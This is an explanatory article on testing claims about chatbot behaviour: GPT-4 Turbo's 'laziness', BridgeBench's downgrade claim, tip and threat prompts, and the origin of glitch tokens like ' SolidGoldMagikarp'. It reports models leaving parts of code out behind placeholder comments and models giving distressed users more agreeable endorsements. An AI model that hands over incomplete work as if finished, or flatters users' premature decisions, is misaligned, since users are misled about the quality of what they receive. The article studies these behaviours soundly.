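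In the Wharton experiment, Meincke and colleagues listed the 20 questions on which "Please" and "I order" differed most, and noted that they hadn't corrected the p-values. Correcting for all 198 questions lowers the threshold to about 0.00025. Seventeen of the 20 differences still pass it, so the large swings on individual questions are real. The researchers also made 18 comparisons of overall scores among the plain, polite and commanding versions, using two models and three pass marks. One had a p-value below 0.05, a 6.6-point difference on GPT-4o mini with p = 0.006. Chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 in 18 comparisons, and this one misses the corrected threshold of 0.0028.

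Repeatedly checking the results has a similar effect. Suppose a tester looks at her data as it comes in and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. If there is no effect and she looks twice, at the halfway point and at the end, her chance of a false positive is about 8% instead of 5%. With ten evenly spaced looks it is about 19%, and with 20 about 25%. If she keeps collecting data and checking indefinitely, she will eventually get a false positive. The temptation to continue is greatest with a result like p = 0.089, when another 80 answers per month would be easy to collect and might settle the matter. She can collect them if she planned for that possibility beforehand and uses a stricter threshold at each look, about 0.029 for two looks.

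Selective posting does the same thing across a crowd. If 200 people each test a false theory, about ten will get a p-value below 0.05, and about five of those will find the effect in the direction the theory predicts. Those five tend to post their results and the other 195 mostly don't, so readers see what look like five independent confirmations.

When the effect is real but small, the posts exaggerate it. With 80 answers per month and Lynch's standard deviation, only a gap of 197 characters or more is significant. If the true gap were 100, about one tester in six would get a significant result, and all of them would report a gap about twice the true size or larger. Averaging the posts would not remove the exaggeration.

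Lynch's result is hard to dismiss on these grounds. If 10,000 people each ran one valid test of a nonexistent effect, the chance that at least one would get a p-value as low as his would be about 0.2%. His experiment's bigger weaknesses are that it used only one task and didn't control for wording, and his p-value doesn't account for either.

### Length as a stand-in for effort

Counting characters is easy and needs no judgment, but a response can be 212 characters shorter because the model left out a function or because it wrote fewer comments. A response can also be longer because the model added a paragraph telling the user to finish the job.

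Suppose length and completeness have a correlation of 0.5, which would be respectable for such a rough measure. Completeness then accounts for 0.5², or 25%, of the variance in length. The remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 550 characters, more than twice the December gap, so the whole gap could come from formatting and chatter. To find out, someone has to grade the answers, for instance by counting how many of the required functions work. The grader shouldn't know which month each answer came from.

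A proxy can also change when the thing it is meant to measure hasn't. In early 2026, some users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tried to use the reasoning text displayed in the company's coding tool to measure how much the model reasoned. According to VentureBeat, an Anthropic employee replied that changes to the summaries of this text had affected the measurements. Outsiders couldn't verify that explanation or use the measurements to rule it out.

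### BridgeBench and the two sets of tasks

The same dispute produced an example of a bad comparison. On April 12, 2026, BridgeMind, which runs a set of tests called BridgeBench, posted that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened (quoted in Okoth, 2026, *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*). BridgeMind said that a week earlier the model had ranked second on BridgeBench's test for hallucinations, or invented facts, with 83.3% accuracy, and that on the retest it ranked tenth, with 68.3%. BridgeMind said this proved its claim.

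Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, noticed that BridgeMind's earlier score for Claude covered six tasks and the new one 30. He reported that on the six shared tasks, Claude had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from one invented fact in one answer, and BridgeMind hadn't repeated the runs. X users later attached a note to the post making a similar point about the task sets.

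The 24 added tasks must have been harder. The model averaged 68.3% over all 30 tasks and 85.4% on the original six, so if all tasks count equally, it averaged about 64% on the new ones. An unchanged model that still scored 87.6% on the original tasks would then have scored about 68.7% on the longer test. The harder tasks would account for nearly all of the 15-point fall, though this estimate is rough because Calcraft's 87.6% doesn't match the 83.3% that BridgeMind published for the earlier run, and the two figures may be different measures.

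Comparing the versions on the tasks they share is the right approach, but six tasks are far too few. A single task losing 13 points while the others stayed the same would lower the average by 2.2 points. Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test will detect 80% of the time. With his example variances for right-or-wrong questions, six tasks answered once by each version could reliably detect only a drop of about 76 points. Detecting a 15-point drop would take about 155 tasks, or about 50 if the model answered each one ten times.

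So BridgeBench gave no good evidence for or against a downgrade. Anthropic did tell reporters that it had adjusted how much its coding tool, Claude Code, reasons by default, but denied that limited computing capacity was the reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). VentureBeat dates the reduction to March 3. If the first BridgeBench run took place in early April, the reduction came weeks before both runs and couldn't have caused a drop between them.

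### A better test

Most of these faults are cheap to avoid, and avoiding them often takes fewer answers than Lynch collected. The number of requests matters most. For a comparison in which the same requests appear under both conditions, Miller's sample-size formula, in the notation used above, is

number of requests = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/n) / gap²

The factor 7.85 gives 80% power at the 0.05 threshold. To detect a gap of 212 characters with τ at 200 and four answers per month for each request, a tester needs 42 requests and 336 answers, about a third of Lynch's total. With one answer per month, she needs 146 requests but only 292 answers. If she doesn't know τ, a pilot with a dozen varied requests will give her a rough value. The requests should come from the kind of work people complained about. Using 40 versions of one coding exercise would bring back the problem that Qiu measured.

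Repeated answers are still useful when questions are scarce. For a test with 198 questions, Miller calculates that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even with unlimited answers, his formula gives a minimum of about 6.6 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions.

Pairing means subtracting the December result from the May result for each request and analyzing the differences. Some programs are ten times as long as others, and subtracting removes that variation. Pairing also rules out a mistake like BridgeBench's, because a task that appears in only one run has no second result to subtract. In one of Miller's examples, where the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a third without requiring more data.

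The tester should also mix the two conditions in random order and use a dated snapshot of the model. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless zero is the setting under study. At zero, a model that had answered one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would always get the first right and the second wrong. In his example, this triples the part of the variance that repeated answers can't remove. Meincke and colleagues used a temperature of zero, and GPT-4o still gave inconsistent answers to many questions.

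Before collecting any data, the tester should post a dated plan that lists the requests, the number of answers, the measure, the statistical test, the control edits and the result that would count against her theory. The plan limits how many comparisons she can try without reporting them and when she can stop, and it gives her a reason to publish even if she finds nothing.

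## Was GPT-4 Turbo lazy, and did tips or pleas help?

Lynch counted characters, so his test couldn't show whether a response was missing a function or a comment. In December 2023 Paul Gauthier, who develops aider, a program that lets a language model edit the files of a software project, built a test that could. He chose tasks for which he knew the right amount of code in advance.

### Counting the missing code

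Programmers complained that GPT-4 Turbo would write a comment such as "…add logic here…" where the code should have been. According to aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, the model did this on only two or three of the 133 short exercises that Gauthier already used for testing, the ones with the most code, so he put together a set of longer tasks. He searched nine popular open-source Python projects for classes (bundles of related functions) containing a long function that could work just as well outside the class, and found 89 suitable files. In each task, the model had to move that function out of its class, keep its name and update the lines that called it, which a programmer would do mostly by cutting and pasting.

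A script checked the result by parsing the edited file into a syntax tree, in which every operation, name and value in the code is a node. Python ignores comments when it builds this tree, so a function loses most of its nodes if the model replaces most of its code with the comment "include original method body". A function containing only a comment won't parse. To pass, the file had to parse, the new function had to have about as many nodes as the old one, and the class had to shrink by about that number. Gauthier called this a basic sanity check, because a file can pass and still contain a mistake, but the scores agreed well with his other measures of laziness, such as the number of new comments containing "…".

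Aider asks the model for edits rather than whole files. In its older format, SEARCH/REPLACE, the model copies the old lines and then writes their replacements. Gauthier compared this with unified diffs, a common format for listing changes between two versions of a file, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks with SEARCH/REPLACE and wrote lazy comments on 12 of them. With unified diffs, it passed 61% and wrote lazy comments on 4.

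The "3X" in the article's title comes from the second pair of numbers, which is weaker evidence than the first. If each task ran once per format, the p-value for 12 against 4 lies between about 0.008 and 0.08, depending on how many tasks produced lazy comments in both formats. The two pairs also measure different things. Failures fell from about 71 tasks to 35, but tasks with lazy comments fell by only 8. In most of the failed tasks, then, the model either left out code without a comment to mark the gap or failed in some other way. For instance, GPT-4's diffs often didn't quite match the file, and when Gauthier switched off aider's tolerance for such mismatches, editing errors on the older exercises rose ninefold. A low score on this test is therefore a sign of trouble with long edits, which can include laziness.

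Gauthier also ran the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 26% with the old format and 59% with the new. About 28% of the files were too large for that model to read, so it could not have scored above 72%. On the rest, it passed about 36% with the old format and 82% with the new. Those figures are well above the November model's, but the shorter files were presumably easier. These results are weak evidence that users were right to remember GPT-4 as more diligent.

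### No hands, and a $2,000 tip

By then users were sharing remedies, telling the chatbot that they were blind or had no hands, that they would pay for good work, or that truncated code traumatized them. Gauthier put all of these in one prompt, with a tip of $2,000, and reran his 89 tasks. Scores fell with both edit formats. He also tried prompts about being tireless and diligent, but unified diffs worked much better.

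Like the winter break theory, the remedies are based on the idea that the model imitates the people whose writing it learned from. People may slow down in December, but they also work harder for money and are more likely to finish a job for someone who can't type the rest. Gauthier's result counts against these appeals, at least in combination. He tested them together, so one may have helped a little while the others did more harm.

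It is weak evidence against imitation in general, since the idea is loose enough to fit almost any outcome. For example, a stranger who promises $2,000 on a programming forum may well get worse answers than one who simply asks. Gauthier's guess about why unified diffs worked is also a kind of imitation theory. Programs usually apply diffs rigidly, so he guessed that a model writing one would be less likely to leave informal notes for a human reader. He didn't test that explanation separately from the format's other advantages, such as its familiarity and simplicity.

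### OpenAI's January fix

On January 25, 2024, OpenAI announced a new preview of GPT-4 Turbo in *New embedding models and API updates*. OpenAI said the model completed tasks like code generation "more thoroughly" and was meant to reduce cases of "laziness". In the announcement, OpenAI did not explain what caused the laziness or what it had changed.

Gauthier ran the new model on the same tasks. It beat the November model with SEARCH/REPLACE, as OpenAI's claim would predict, but did worse with unified diffs. He put the second result in the headline of aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*. That is fair for someone deciding which model to use with aider, because both models did best with unified diffs. But the headline is too strong as a conclusion about OpenAI's claim, because the two formats gave opposite results and most ChatGPT users were asking for code in an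 ordinary chat, where the model uses neither format.

The scores with unified diffs appear in aider's *Refactoring leaderboard*:

| GPT-4 Turbo version | Tasks completed correctly | Tasks with edits in the correct format |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50.6% | 39.3% |
| January 2024 | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| April 2024 | 34.1% | 30.7% |

The January model kept to the format more often than the November model but completed fewer tasks, so worse formatting can't explain its lower score. The scores also vary for other reasons. The November model scored 50.6% in this table but 61% in Gauthier's December 2023 article, with the same edit format and number of tasks. Random variation or a later change in aider could have caused that difference, which is more than half as large as the gap between the November and January models.

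Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (April 2024) called the newest version the laziest GPT-4 Turbo "by a significant margin", though the leaderboard shows it level with the January version. In either case, it did no better on this test than the January version, which was supposed to have fixed the laziness three months earlier.

### From a joke about tips to an experiment

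Mauran reported in *ChatGPT gives longer responses if you 'tip it $200'* that the tipping idea began in late 2023, when the programmer Theia Vogel was joking on X about ChatGPT asking for a tip and another user wondered whether a tip would improve its work. Vogel asked for code using PyTorch, a machine learning library, and added that she wouldn't tip, would tip $20, or would tip $200. She collected five answers for each version and reported on X that, compared with the plain request, the answers were 2% shorter when she refused to tip, 6% longer for $20 and 11% longer for $200.

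Five answers is a small sample. If their lengths varied as much as Lynch's did, by about 15% of the average, the standard error of each comparison was about 9.5%, and even the $200 result is only a little more than one standard error from zero. The order of the four averages is more suggestive, since it is what someone who believed in tips would predict. If the offers had no effect, the averages would come out in that order one time in 24. That was a good reason to run a bigger test, but not to start offering chatbots tips.

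Max Woolf ran a bigger test in February 2024. To avoid rewarding length, he asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for stories of exactly 200 characters and measured how far each was from that length. He generated 100 stories for each incentive. The rewards included tips of $500 to $100,000, concert tickets, world peace and entry to heaven. The threats included fines, losing all one's friends, and death, which he tried in lower case and in capitals. He then paired each of nine rewards, or no reward, with each of nine threats, or no threat. He generated 30 stories for each of these 100 combinations, then 200 new stories for each of the best six.

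Some incentives appeared to work. Promising world peace brought the stories closer to 200 characters, and threatening death in capitals did better than threatening it in lower case. But Woolf scored each story by its squared error, so a single story of 1,200 characters counted as much as 400 stories that missed the target by 50 characters. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which incentive happened to produce the longest stories. He also compared the distribution of lengths with and without each incentive, and most of the p-values were high.

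In a second experiment, Woolf had GPT-4 Turbo write one news article under each of the 100 combinations, and had GPT-4 judge whether the writing needed edits. He found no pattern. The best-scoring combination was a promise to make the model's mother proud and a threat to fire it, each of which had done badly in the first experiment. With only one article per combination, that score could be chance. Woolf suspected that tips had some effect, but he called the result inconclusive. Neither experiment tested the original complaint, which was about unfinished code.

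### Helping on one question, hurting on another

In May 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said on a podcast that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". Researchers at the Wharton School tested whether threats and offers of tips help, and published a report in August. According to Search Engine Journal, they found that some of these prompts improved responses by up to 36% on some questions, but warned that users should expect unpredictable results.

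The 36% figure comes from the questions that gained most, so a user can't rely on it to predict how a threat will affect the next question. Over a whole test, losses on other questions can nearly cancel such gains, as they did when Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you". Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows That Offering Tips To ChatGPT Improves Responses* reported a 45% improvement for tips, but this was also an "up to" figure, from an earlier study of 26 prompting strategies.

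*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six emotions on six sets of questions by putting a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before each question. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, no emotion changed any of four models' accuracy by more than 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the questions without adding emotion lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The effects of emotion varied more on questions about social situations, where a person's feelings are more relevant, but no emotion was consistently best.

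Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On new questions, its choices did at least as well as the average result from using one fixed emotion throughout, on all five tests where they tried it. This is good evidence that some of the variation on single questions is predictable, because the program would have had nothing to learn from pure noise. The variation may have little to do with emotion, though, since a program choosing among six neutral sentences might do equally well.

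Small tests still produce positive results. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Penn State researchers got better answers from GPT-4o as their prompts grew ruder. They used 50 multiple-choice questions, so each answer changed the accuracy score by two percentage points. The Wharton comparison had tested the same model on 198 harder questions and found no reliable overall difference.

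### Bonuses for 23 newer models

The largest test of tips on recent models comes from *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists of whether people in online experiments could hand their paid tasks to a chatbot. They gave 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight such tasks, among them adding numbers, solving small Sudoku puzzles and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts, so each prompt's average below is based on 3,680 answers.

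| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no payment | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |

Based on the regression's standard errors, the average effect of the bonus was somewhere between a loss of about one point and a gain of about two. Several of the reported p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but the estimates show no clear effect. The human-participant prompt directly tested the idea that a model works harder for money because it imitates people. If it does, telling the model that it is a person should help make it respond more to the bonus, but this made no difference.

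A language model computes afresh for every token it writes, and the prompt affects how many it writes. Belotti and colleagues' conclusion that models have no effort to adjust, because each query sets off a fixed computation, is therefore too strong. Their experiment also can't show whether a bonus would reduce the laziness of 2023, because all eight tasks have short answers. A model can't leave part of a one-number answer for the user to fill in. With only 20 answers per model and task, they would also have missed most effects limited to one model on one task.

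Emotional appeals can still change a chatbot's answers to questions that have no correct answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes 324 conversations in which six commercial models advised users about changing careers, expanding a business or emigrating. The users were cold, neutral or distressed. On a scale from 0 to 100, distress raised support for the user's premature decision by 22.6 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.2 with GPT-5.5. Only Claude Opus showed no significant change. The study covered only three scenarios, and an automated grader produced the scores. But a plea that barely improves a chatbot's arithmetic may well make it more agreeable, and a user could easily mistake that for better work.

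### A symptom without a cause

Gauthier's results narrow down the explanations for GPT-4 Turbo's laziness. He used a dated snapshot through the API, so ChatGPT's own system prompt can't have caused the laziness he measured. The model also wasn't simply unable to write the missing code, since the same snapshot completed about three times as many tasks when he changed the edit format. Its training had apparently left it more inclined to abbreviate in some contexts than in others. His test can't show whether OpenAI had rewarded short answers, to save money or because raters liked them, or whether the habit was an accident of one training run, as the company's remarks in December 2023 suggested.

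By October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 92.1% of the 89 tasks, up from 64.0% for the version released in June. Programmers could get complete code by choosing a different format or model, without knowing why GPT-4 Turbo had been leaving parts out.

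## Why did " SolidGoldMagikarp" break GPT-3?

Programmers never found out why GPT-4 Turbo left out code. In early 2023, outsiders had got much further in explaining an odder fault in GPT-3, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-3 used the same tokenizer as GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with public weights, so anyone could look up GPT-3's tokens.

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the fault by accident while doing research at SERI-MATS, an AI safety training program. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) describes a way to search for prompts that make a model produce a chosen word. The method relies on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent its tokens. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, which can be treated as a position in 768-dimensional space. Tokens with related meanings tend to lie close together.

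To see how far this held, they sorted the tokens into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts each token in the group whose average position is closest. They then looked for the token nearest to each cluster's average, expecting a typical member. Instead, the same few strings turned up for unrelated clusters, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). Most of the time, the string wasn't in the cluster whose average it was nearest to.

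Rumbelow and Watkins first guessed, wrongly, that these tokens had the smallest embeddings, meaning those closest to zero. They then guessed that many of the tokens lay near the average position of all 50,257 tokens, which was true for the smallest GPT-2 and for GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI that uses the same vocabulary. This also helps explain the clusters. The words in a cluster differ from one another in hundreds of directions, and those differences cancel out in the average, so a cluster's average can be closer to the middle of all the tokens than to any of its own words. A token in the middle would then be the nearest one to many of these averages at once.

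### "You are a banana"

Rumbelow and Watkins found nothing useful about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, which gave bewildering answers. They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string and sent them to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They used this model instead of ChatGPT because ChatGPT was changing from day to day and had no temperature setting.

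GPT-3 often failed when asked to repeat strings such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Sometimes it evaded the request with a reply such as "I can't hear you." Sometimes it substituted another word, as did ChatGPT, which reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", davinci-instruct-beta replied, "You're a jerk."

The answers also varied at a temperature of zero. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", the model answered "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that when a model is very uncertain about the next token, it gives several tokens almost the same score, and rounding errors then determine which one it picks. The two sentences begin with the same two words, so one near-tie at the third word would be enough to produce both answers. A commenter replied that the probabilities from OpenAI's API also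 varied by about 1% between identical calls on ordinary prompts. The odd tokens probably made a general fault easier to notice.

Rumbelow and Watkins then put all 50,257 tokens into requests of this kind. Davinci-instruct-beta repeated all but a few thousand. They gave those to ChatGPT in lists of 50, which left 374 problem tokens. They judged 241 of these "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". They called the other 133 "truly weird", and later additions brought that list to 141, or about 0.3% of the vocabulary. They separated the two groups by judgment, and the search could have missed a token that the model happened to repeat correctly once.

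They called these tokens anomalous, weird or forbidden before settling on "glitch tokens". *Glitch Tokens* (2023), an index page on LessWrong, the forum where they published, defines the term only by anomalous output, so a token can qualify whatever the cause.

### How a string gets a token but no training

OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer with a simple procedure called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the pair of neighboring tokens that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. Then it counts again and merges the next most common pair. OpenAI ran 50,000 of these merges.

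Take a tiny text with "gold" five times, "old" twice and "golf" once:

| Merge | Most common pair | Times it occurs | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + l | 8 | ol |
| 2 | ol + d | 7 | old |
| 3 | g + old | 5 | gold |

The procedure that builds the vocabulary depends only on counts, so a long, meaningless string gets its own token if it occurs often enough in the text used.

The model then learns from text that may differ from the text used to build the tokenizer. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of how to detect such tokens automatically, developers typically build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that OpenAI built GPT-2's tokenizer on raw web text but chose the training text more carefully. Many of the strings looked as if they came from game logs, Reddit threads and the backends of online shops, which a careful selection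 might leave out.

If a token never appears in the training text, its embedding carries almost no information about how people use the string, because training changes an embedding usefully only when the model reads that token. A comment under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* explained why such a token is also hard to produce. Every training step lowers the scores of all the tokens that don't come next, so it always lowers the score of a token that never appears. To repeat a token, the model has to read it and then write it, but it can't read this one properly and has learned never to write it.

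One informal test strongly supports this account. A reader of the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, asked ChatGPT to repeat "rawdownload" in quotation marks and got "LL". Without the quotation marks, ChatGPT repeated it correctly. The quotation marks changed how the word was tokenized. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is a single token, number 30,905. After a space, the tokenizer splits it into two common tokens, " raw" and "download".

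A commenter passed on a friend's suggestion that quotation marks make errors more likely by cutting the string off from its context. But Rumbelow and Watkins had used quotation marks in their requests too, and the model had repeated the vast majority of the vocabulary without trouble, so quotation marks alone can't be the cause. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the errors either. In another test, GPT-2 and GPT-J repeated glitch tokens less successfully than random strings of letters and digits, which were just as meaningless but made of ordinary tokens.

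### Tokens that cannot occur in the text

The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins published for GPT-J are better evidence that these tokens got little or no training. Of the 50 tokens nearest the center, 13 are single bytes that can't be displayed. Their numbers in the vocabulary match the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text on the web. These tokens can't have appeared in properly encoded training text, so their positions show that unused tokens end up near the center.

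Those 13 tokens lie between 0.0626 and 0.0640 from the center. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is at 0.0628, while the average token is at 1.00, about 16 times as far away. A token that hardly occurred in GPT-J's training text would be expected to lie this close to the center. The other 37 of the nearest 50 tokens are all on the list of 141 that misbehaved in OpenAI's models. The two lists aren't fully independent, since the research began with tokens near the center, but 37 tokens chosen at random would include about 0.1 listed tokens on average.

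Being near the center doesn't itself make a token misbehave. In GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2, the same tokens tended to be as far from the center as possible. *SolidGoldMagikarp II* suggests that unused embeddings stay close to their starting values, which may differ between models. OpenAI hadn't published GPT-3's embeddings, so nobody outside the company could check where the tokens lay in that model. The evidence for GPT-3 therefore comes from its behavior and from open models with the same vocabulary.

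### Counting to infinity on Reddit

The explanation also holds only if these strings were common somewhere. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* reported finding " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " Smartstocks", " Adinida" and " RandomRedditorWithNo" together in a file on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upward by posting successive numbers. The file belonged to a program that kept the forum's leaderboard.

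Some members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of these comments. Their names would be very frequent in a raw collection of Reddit comments, but a filter that removed comments without real text would remove nearly every occurrence from the training data. The comments are a more likely source than the leaderboard, which lists each name only once per copy. This is an inference, because outsiders don't have the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer.

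*SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the post in which Rumbelow and Watkins traced more of the tokens, reports that " davidjl" was a fragment of another counter's username, davidjl123. The creator of TPPStreamerBot explained in the comments on the first post that the program had reposted messages from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that thousands of people played together by typing commands.

Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer whose username is the token " gmaxwell", guessed that someone at OpenAI had noticed an early model defaming him and Peter Todd, whose username is also a glitch token, and had filtered out the text that mentioned them. Both men had been targets of abuse on Reddit. Maxwell presented this as a wild guess, and there is no evidence for it. Watkins reported in the discussion of *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that GPT-3 associated " gmaxwell" with Bitcoin, so if there was a filter, it missed some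 of the text.

The counters' names may not have been completely unused either. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and, for a time, " Smartstocks" as "406". If the model had been trained on even a little of r/counting, it would have learned to associate those names with numbers. But two examples are weak evidence, and at other times ChatGPT repeated " Smartstocks" as "Followers".

### Lao Mein's search for the rest

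In 2024, a LessWrong user called Lao Mein searched for the glitch tokens that still had no known source. For *Glitch Token Catalog*, Lao Mein ran GPT-2's tokenizer on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and recorded which tokens appeared in each of its 20,610 files. The counts below are numbers of files, and each file holds many web pages, so they understate how often a common token occurs.

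| Token | Files containing it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| "cffff" | 156 | Codes for colored text in World of Warcraft |
| "@#&" | 25 | Censored swear words in 24 files; a script for a Minecraft add-on, with over 3,000 uses, in the other |
| " UCHIJ" | 5 | The string "UCHIJAAAA" in Minecraft crash logs |
| "EStreamFrame" | 0 | A Python library for the game store Steam |
| "?????-?????-" | 0 | Unknown |
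| ".[" | 20,604 | Mostly references in Wikipedia articles |

The rarest tokens in OpenWebText overlapped heavily with the known glitch tokens. Lao Mein also chose tokens for their rarity and tried them on GPT-2, and most of them behaved as glitch tokens. This is stronger evidence than finding a rare source for a token already known to be odd, because the prediction could have failed. However, OpenWebText is only a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and GPT-3 was trained on much more text than GPT-2.

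The search also found strings that came almost entirely from a single website. Faulty conversion between text encodings can turn ordinary characters into long runs of "ÃÂ". One site had over 600,000 of these letters in a few old comments. GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for runs of this pair in lengths that double up to 64, as expected from a procedure that repeatedly merges the most common adjacent tokens.

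The token ".[" is a problem for any explanation based on rarity alone, since nearly every file contains it. Lao Mein proposed that the model learns to ignore any token, rare or common, that gives no useful information about what comes next. For example, it might ignore a bit of Japanese in an English article. But a request to repeat ".[" could also fail because the model treats it as stray punctuation, and the original search was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

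Lao Mein's proposal does account for the evasive replies. When a reader asked ChatGPT what "龍喚士", another glitch token, meant, it replied that the question lacked context. When asked to repeat the question, it answered, "What is?" If the string dropped out of the message, a reply like "I can't hear you" is reasonable.

### Fragments of longer tokens

In the "gold" example, the tokenizer had to create "ol" before it could create "old". After all three merges, "ol" remained a separate token only in "golf". Without that word, "ol" would have stayed in the vocabulary but no longer appeared as a token in the text.

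The same thing happened in GPT-2. Its tokenizer created the token " practition" as an intermediate step in building " practitioner" and " practitioners", which have tokens of their own. Lao Mein found " practition" in only 13 files, mostly in misspellings, words broken across lines and rare forms such as "practitioning".

Token numbers follow the order of the merges, so they reveal other fragments too. The tokens "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40,240, 40,241 and 40,242. Each was the most common remaining pair as soon as the previous token was created, so the shorter strings must have occurred almost entirely inside the longest one. A fragment's number can also be far from those of the longer tokens that contain it. The token " practition" is number 17,629, thousands of places before the longer words that account for nearly all its occurrences.

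GPT-J's embeddings fit this account. If fragments almost never appear alone, they should look untrained even when the full string has had some training:

| Full string | Distance from center | Fragment | Distance from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" | 0.143 | "oreAndOnline" | 0.063 |
| "TPPStreamerBot" | 0.108 | "StreamerBot" | 0.063 |
| " externalToEVAOnly" | 0.089 | " externalToEVA" | 0.064 |
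| " TheNitromeFan" | 0.064 | " TheNitrome" | 0.064 |
| " SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.063 | "GoldMagikarp" | 0.063 |

In the top three rows, only the fragment is as close to the center as the 13 impossible bytes. In the bottom two, both the fragment and the full string are. An exception is "reportprint", a fragment of "embedreportprint", which is farther from the center than the longer token.

A fragment such as " practition" can become a glitch token even if the developer builds the tokenizer and trains the model on the same text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) attributes glitch tokens to a mismatch between the two bodies of text, and that explanation fits " SolidGoldMagikarp".

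### Why "distribute"?

None of this explains why models repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" in particular. In a February 2023 Twitter thread, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, a user reported that ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably said "distribute", text-davinci-002 said "disperse", and code-davinci-002 often said either. Other instruction-following models did something else. The user took the word as evidence of which models shared a base model.

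Two words with such similar meanings suggest that the related models inherited an embedding that worked a bit like a word for spreading things out. If training had barely changed that embedding, its apparent meaning could be an accident of its random starting values. Someone in the thread sensibly asked how similar the two tokens' embeddings were, but checking required the weights of a closed model.

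Other outputs are no better understood. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of many thousands of GPT-3 completions contained " newcom", a harmless token that the models could easily repeat. They found no sign of this in GPT-2 or GPT-J. They wondered whether " newcom" had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but had no way to check.

The insults and ominous remarks encouraged people to look for a hidden meaning. One reader gave GPT-3 a list of glitch tokens, described it as a coded language for something's "internal state and objectives", and asked for a sentence in it. GPT-3's sentence began, "I am a powerful being." Another commenter suggested trying random strings or ordinary tokens instead. With no list at all, the same prompt produced "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the wording of the request was enough to elicit this kind of claim.

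Lao Mein suggested, mostly as a joke, that the creepy answers came from the SCP stories, online horror fiction written as scientific reports with words blacked out. A model that had learned to ignore a glitch token might treat it like one of those blanks. In a test, black blocks sometimes made GPT-2 switch from computer code to an SCP story. But that is expected of a model trained on the stories, so it doesn't show that glitch tokens have the same effect. Lao Mein put the chance that the idea mattered at under 1%.

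On February 14, nine days after the first post, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, which could now repeat the tokens. The older GPT-3 models still misbehaved in OpenAI's developer tools, and people kept experimenting with them until OpenAI retired them.

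## Did the explanation of glitch tokens hold for other models?

The explanation of " SolidGoldMagikarp" was based on one vocabulary, and the search behind it began with tokens that already looked odd. If the explanation holds for other models, a token that a model has hardly trained on should be detectable from its embedding, and the model should fail to repeat it. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere tested this on 24 models with public weights.

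An under-trained token is one the model saw rarely or never in training. The term describes a cause rather than a symptom, so we need evidence to show that under-trained tokens and glitch tokens are the same.

### Where training leaves an unused token

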